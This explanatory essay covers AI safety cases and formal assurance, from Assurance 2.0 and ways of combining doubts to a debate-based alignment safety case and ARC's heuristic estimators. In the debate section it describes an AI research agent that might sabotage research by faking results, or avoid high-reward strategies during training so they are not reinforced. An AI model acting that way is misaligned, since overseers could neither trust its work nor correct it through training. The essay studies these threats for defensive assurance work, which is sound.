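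A theorem can serve as evidence for one claim in a safety argument, such as the claim that a program meets its specification. The argument then also depends on the proof checker being reliable, the installed program being the one that was verified, and the specification correctly describing the intended behavior. A theorem can also connect claims. If it states that D follows from A, B and C, the proof establishes that connection, but other evidence has to support A, B and C.

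Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for writing safety cases, requires every step of the argument to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true as well. Most steps are in ordinary English, so people have to judge whether they meet this standard. Suppose the shop argues that it has dealt with every hazard because it has dealt with every hazard on its list. This step isn't deductive, because the list may be incomplete. Under Assurance 2.0, the argument also needs a "side-claim" that the list is complete, and somebody has to support that claim.

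Graydon (2015), in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, objects that such a change only moves the uncertainty. That is true, but the safety case now states the uncertainty separately, so a reviewer can ask about it.

Authors also record "defeaters", specific reasons a step might be wrong. The case is finished when they are confident that no credible new information would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby think that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works, which makes this standard hard to meet for a trained network.

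### Whether formalising the argument helps

Rushby has also proposed translating parts of the argument itself into logic, so that a theorem prover can check them. A reviewer could then delete an assumption and see which conclusions no longer follow.

Graydon surveyed twenty papers with proposals of this general kind and found no substantial evidence in any of them that the benefits outweigh the costs. In his example of what a checker would miss, a computer is given "the Desert Bank is a bank" and "banks are next to rivers", and correctly derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The checker would miss the problem because the same symbol stands for both meanings of "bank".

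Mistakes like this seem to be the common ones. An earlier review of three real safety arguments found 45 fallacies, including 16 uses of the wrong reasons and 10 misuses of language. None was strictly an error of logical form, so it is unclear whether a checker would have caught any. Also, many of the people who need to read a safety case, such as managers and mechanical engineers, can't read formal logic.

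AI has since made it much easier to translate arguments into logic, which weakens the objection about effort but not the objections about readers or ambiguous words. Graydon's criticism doesn't apply to proofs about code, because the program and its specification are already formal.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the shop has a theorem that no customer will lose money in the coming year if three assumptions hold. "Loses money" means that a customer doesn't receive a refund she is owed. The shop's staff estimate the probability that each assumption is false:

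| Assumption | Doubt |
|---|---|
| The processor and operating system behave as the proof's models describe | 0.1% |
| The payment service sends every refund to the card the program names | 2% |
| The shop's records list every refund a customer is owed | 5% |

A customer can lose money only if at least one assumption is false. The probability that at least one is false is at most the sum of the three doubts, 7.1 per cent, whether or not the assumptions are independent. If they are independent, it is about 7.0 per cent. If they tend to fail together, it could be as low as 5 per cent.

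Almost all of the doubt comes from the payment service and the records, which nobody has tested. A shorter proof confirmed by a second checker would still depend on the same three assumptions, so the total would stay at 7.1 per cent. Certainty about the processor and operating system would lower the total only to 7 per cent. If the shop spent a month comparing its records with customers' letters and reduced the doubt about the records to 1 per cent, the total would fall to 3.1 per cent.

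A different theorem could help if it did not need one of the doubtful assumptions. The total also leaves out the chance that the formal definition of "loses money" does not match the intended meaning. If the staff put that chance at 3 per cent, the total rises to 10.1 per cent.

### Objections to the numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby used to offer this sum of doubts as a general method, but they no longer do. In a large safety case the total soon becomes too high to be useful, and the method ignores the reasons why a claim has several parts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, show how much those reasons matter. Here three smaller claims have confidences of 90, 85 and 80 per cent:

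| How the smaller claims support the larger one | Confidence in the larger claim |
|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are related | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| All are needed, and each builds on the one before | 76.1%, given estimates of how they are related |
| Each covers an equal share of the hazards | 85% |
| Each is a different kind of evidence for the same thing, with independent doubts | 99.7% |

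The shop's theorem needs all three assumptions, so adding the doubts gives a valid limit. Averaging them would give a confidence of 97.6 per cent, which can't be right because it is higher than the shop's confidence in its records alone.

Adding up the doubts can still be far too pessimistic. Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, considered a claim that a company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. They were 48 per cent confident that the company would detect a new kind of cyberattack in time, 81 per cent that it would then update its safety case, and 56 per cent that it would then take the system offline. The doubts add up to 115 per cent, which leaves no confidence in the claim. But each figure is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the correct confidence is the product of the three figures, about 22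 per cent.

Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument and found that every one could produce implausible results. With one method, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should check the argument's logic before calculating anything, and that this check would lead them to reject a case with such a doubtful list.

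A more basic objection is that the inputs are guesses. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious worries about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. Words can also mislead, as when officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Some researchers avoid probabilities and count how many defeaters they have resolved, such as 17 out of 20. But *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this count doesn't determine how much confidence resolving each one should add.

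Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that the absolute values "carry little significance" and are meant for comparison. The shop should therefore treat 7.1 per cent as a reason to work on its records first, not as a forecast.

Leaving out an awkward assumption can also make the result of this kind of calculation look better. A formal theorem offers some protection, because a proof that needs the assumption about the records will fail without it. But the proof checker won't detect an assumption hidden in a definition.

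### A safety case based on debate

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have sketched a safety case for an AI whose work people can't easily judge. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), an AI company uses an agent to do AI research in an offline data centre. After perhaps 12 hours the agent returns a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The developers train it through debate, and their case has four main claims:

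| Claim | Proof or calculation | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game | A proof that debaters with realistic computing power can reach one | Signs that training has levelled off, and that the agent hasn't avoided high-scoring strategies |
| In any such equilibrium, the agent is rarely wrong | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as a far slower process that examines every argument | Trial debates with human judges, and tests of the model that imitates them |
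| The agent's error rate stays low in use | | Continued training, with checks that it is set up correctly |
| A low error rate can't lead to an unacceptable outcome | A calculation of how many bad actions the agent could take | Experts' analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would require |

Buhl and colleagues identify the proofs a developer would need but don't supply them. The theorem about prover-estimator debate partly supplies the second proof, provided that small errors in the answers don't change the conclusion. Their sketch doesn't yet include evidence that this condition holds.

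The largest gap is that an agent might avoid trying certain high-reward strategies during training so that training doesn't reinforce them. Nobody knows how to rule this out reliably. Human judges may also make systematic mistakes, which a theorem about debate can't remove. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

The last claim limits where the case applies. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions and at most ten (0.1 per cent) are bad. The developers assume the worst, that all ten are part of one plan, and must show that sabotage would take more than ten bad actions. If a single action could cause a catastrophe, the argument would fail.

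The more recent *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal methods as only one type of evidence, alongside behavioural tests, comparisons with other systems and studies of a model's internals. Moon and Varshney's proof about the agent framework PocketFlow, for example, could support a claim that an agent can't take forbidden actions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying a system after it has been developed, whereas safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life. Starting early is particularly important for proofs because they depend on early design choices.

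### Heuristic arguments

A proof must assume the worst case for anything it leaves unexplained, as the compact proofs about tiny transformers do. The Alignment Research Center, which posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, is looking for a formal standard that is weaker than proof and doesn't require these worst-case assumptions.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a rule mathematicians often use informally, which is to treat two quantities as independent unless there is an argument that they aren't.

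Suppose the refund agent misreads the order in 1 per cent of messages, and a fraud filter fails on 2 per cent. A refund goes wrong only if both happen on the same message. From these figures alone, a proof can show only that this happens in at most 1 per cent of messages. The presumption of independence gives 1 per cent of 2 per cent, or 1 message in 5,000.

Then somebody points out that both errors occur only when a customer sends a photo of her receipt, which a tenth of customers do. For those messages, the error rates are 10 and 20 per cent. If the errors are otherwise independent, both occur in 2 per cent of that tenth, or 1 message in 500. The new argument raises the estimate tenfold, and another could change it again. Further arguments can't overturn a valid proof in this way.

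A heuristic estimator is a procedure that takes a quantity and a list of such arguments and returns an estimate. Christiano and colleagues ask whether any estimator can use all the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones. The choice of arguments also matters because a company could submit only those that make its product look safe. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores the further requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. For example, if we can already tell that the next argument will probably raise an estimate, the current estimate is too low.

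*Competing with sampling* describes a more concrete goal that the Alignment Research Center adopted in 2025, which is to learn more about a network's outputs than random sampling reveals. Sampling is poor at finding rare disasters. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 99 per cent chance of missing it. The group conjectures that whenever sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that works from the network's structure can do at least as well. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton reports that methods using a model's internals have beaten simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs.

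The clearest result so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), which presents a method for estimating a network's average loss without running it on any samples. For wide, simple layered networks, the method is substantially more efficient than sampling, in theory and in experiments. But these networks have random weights, as networks do before training. Training creates the structure that safety researchers care about and gives the parts of a network many more ways to depend on one another.

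Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a long-term plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. This would require a mathematical function that scores outcomes as good or bad, so harm would still have to be defined. The estimator would also have to stay accurate as training lowers its estimates, since training might lower them by exploiting cases where the presumption of independence fails.

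### Unearned confidence

A valid proof of one part can make a whole safety case look stronger than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how well a piece of evidence E distinguishes a claim C from its opposite. One measure of this, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking, is

log [P(E if C is true) / P(E if C is false)]

Let E be "Lean accepts the proof" and C be "the shop's records list every refund owed". Lean is as likely to accept the proof if the records are incomplete as if they are complete, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The proof therefore provides no evidence that the records are complete. The same proof would score very highly for the claim that the program never names the wrong card.

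Defenders of formal methods can reply that a theorem's assumptions are explicit, so people can monitor them while the system is in use. The shop could compare its payments with the payment service's reports every night, and phone a few customers each week to ask whether it owes them anything. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that helps to show what this is worth:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

P is the probability that the safety argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it isn't. For the shop, P is at least 0.929 and R₁ is 0. If a false assumption would give a 30 per cent chance that some customer loses money during the year, the total risk R is at most about 2.1 per cent. If monitoring catches false assumptions early enough to cut that chance to 5 per cent, R is at most about 0.4 per cent, with no change to the proof.

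Some assumptions are harder to monitor. In the debate sketch, for example, nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether the agent avoided certain strategies during training. Monitoring also covers only the listed assumptions, not mistakes in the definitions.
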